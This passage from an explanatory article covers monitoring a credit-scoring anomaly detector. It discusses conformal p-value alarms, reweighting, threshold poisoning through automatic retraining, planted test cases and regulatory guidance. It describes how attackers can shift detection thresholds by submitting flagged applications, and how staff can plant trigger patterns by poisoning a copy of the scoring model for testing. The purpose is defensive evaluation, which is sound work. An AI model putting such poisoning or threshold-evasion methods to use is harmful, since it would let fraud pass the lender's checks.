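This separates a single odd record from an odd stream fairly well. A lone application at (2, −2) multiplies the total by 50, and the ordinary records after it shrink the total again. Six applications in a row with p-values of 4% multiply it by 244, although the 0.1% threshold wouldn't flag any of them.

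After 100 ordinary records, the total is typically a few billionths, so the test would be slow to react to a later change. To avoid this, one version in the software keeps starting new bets. The 1% limit requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, which isn't strictly true when they all rely on one fixed held-out set. It is therefore better to treat the alarm as a reason to investigate than as an exact probability.

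The investigation should start with where the unusual records come from. Higher credit limits would affect every branch and product, whereas a fraud ring or a dishonest broker would probably show up in one or two channels. AnoMATE's dashboard plots the 100 highest-scoring records by their codes, so a reviewer can see whether they form a group.

If the mix of customers has changed but each kind of customer is the same as before, the lender can reweight the held-out records instead of replacing them. For example, if recent arrivals have gone from 2% of applicants to 10%, each of them in the held-out set counts five times and everyone else counts about 0.92 times. Reweighting can't help with kinds of customer that don't appear in the held-out set. The lender should also know the cause of the change before reweighting, because a wave of fraudulent applications changes the mix too, and reweighting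 would give more influence to any held-out records that resemble them.

### What automatic retraining can absorb

Automatically refreshing the data helps the detector keep up with a changing population, but an attacker can exploit it. For example, suppose the software keeps the latest 9,999 applications as its held-out set, and an attacker submits ten applications at (2, −2). The detector flags all ten, but they still enter the held-out set. An eleventh application at the same point then has a p-value of 11/10,000, or 0.11%, and passes. The ten applications moved the threshold without changing the autoencoder. If the software also retrains the autoencoder on them, their reconstruction error may fall too.

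Leaving out every flagged record causes a different problem, because each refresh then removes the most unusual 0.1% of normal applicants and slightly lowers the next threshold. The false positive rate rises to 0.2% after one refresh and about 1.3% after twelve, and the added false positives are applicants for whom the detector already worked worst.

A better rule is to return flagged records to the reference data once a reviewer has checked them against documents, and to leave out any that turn out to be false. The lender can also cap the share of records from any one broker or branch, and wait a few months before adding new records so that fraud has time to surface. These steps don't stop a patient attacker whose applications stay just under the threshold, so the lender should keep the original reference data as a fixed point of comparison.

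Before a retrained detector goes live, the lender can run it alongside the old one and list the records that only the old one flags. If the difference comes from a market-wide change, such as higher card limits, the list will contain a wide mix of applicants. If it contains thirty applications with the same job title, loan term and amount, someone should review them before the switch.

Regulators have begun to ask when retraining effectively produces a new model. In a letter about its guideline, OSFI says institutions should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. Under Singapore's draft rules of November 2025, firms would similarly have to determine which changes are significant enough to require revalidation, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. For a detector, one sensible criterion is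 a drop in the number of planted test cases it catches.

### Testing with planted cases

The lender can't measure recall from live traffic because it doesn't know what the detector missed. It can instead plant test cases in a private copy of the system that has the same software and thresholds but makes no real decisions. These cases should include at least known errors, unusual combinations and triggers.

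Known errors, such as a missing zero in an income, come from the lender's correction history. To make an unusual combination, staff can replace one value in a real record with another applicant's, which keeps each value ordinary on its own. For triggers, they choose a pattern, use it to poison the training data of a copy of the scoring model, and confirm that the copy responds to it. They then add the pattern to applications that the clean model refuses and count how many the copy approves without the detector flagging them. This is harmless as long as the tampered copy never leaves the test system.

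The table shows the share of altered records that the linear autoencoder would flag at two thresholds, labelled by their false positive rates. These shares are calculated, again assuming a normal distribution.

| Planted change | 1% threshold | 0.1% threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limit lowered by 2 standard deviations | 97% | 88% |
| Limit lowered by 1 standard deviation | 37% | 15% |
| Limit copied from a random applicant | 42% | 30% |
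| Income and limit both raised by 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |

The stricter threshold lowers recall only slightly on large errors but by more than half on smaller ones, so the lender has to test at the threshold it will use. It should also report recall for each type separately, because the right-hand column's 33% average would hide that the detector almost never catches the last type. The 30% for copied limits counts some correct decisions as misses. A limit copied from a random applicant often suits the income in the new record, so that record isn't unusual and the detector is right to pass it.

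The test needs enough cases of each type of anomaly to estimate recall precisely. If the detector catches 30 out of 200 cases, recall is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 21%.

A lender that uses planted cases to tune its detector should keep some trigger patterns out of tuning and use them only in the final test. Sharma added 40 artificial fraud rings to the PaySim data, each with five accounts and six transfers. Of the 39 ring transfers in the test set, the basic classifier caught 30, and a version with features describing the account network caught all 39. But transfers from the same ring could be in both the training and test data, so the result shows only that the classifier can recognise more examples of a pattern it has already seen.

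The people who built the detector shouldn't design the test cases, and the supplier shouldn't see the cases. Staff should repeat the test after every retraining and every supplier update, then delete the altered records so that none enter the reference data.

### What have firms and supervisors published?

No bank, central bank or payment firm appears to have published live results for an autoencoder that screens records before a scoring model. The AnoMATE report comes closest, but it describes a test on past data and doesn't give figures for how many alerts staff handled or how many of the alerts were correct.

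On the German loan data, COPOD, ECOD and PCA ran out of memory, and LOF had not finished after 24 hours. Isolation forest finished, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.232, compared with 0.353 for AnoMATE. On a simulated set of online purchases, isolation forest did better, with 0.344 to AnoMATE's 0.254. Sattarov and colleagues say that training takes too long without graphics processors, which a small lender may not have.

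Supervisors mostly write about monitoring the model as a whole. The Federal Reserve's April guidance describes checking whether a model still performs as expected when clients, products or the relevance of the data change. Group-level tests on p-values would fit that description. The guidance also recommends that banks validate and monitor what they buy, even though a vendor may withhold its code and data. A detector trained on the bank's own records is one of the few checks that doesn't require the vendor's code or data.

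The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has gone further, issuing final guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover every kind of AI at every financial institution. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that credit decisions and insurance underwriting will need stricter controls, and that firms should consider contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before they adopt a supplier's AI. Firms have until October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing and monitoring.

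If a firm can't reduce the risk from a supplier's AI to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. A lender that already runs a simple scorecard beside its main model could suspend the main model the same day and keep lending.
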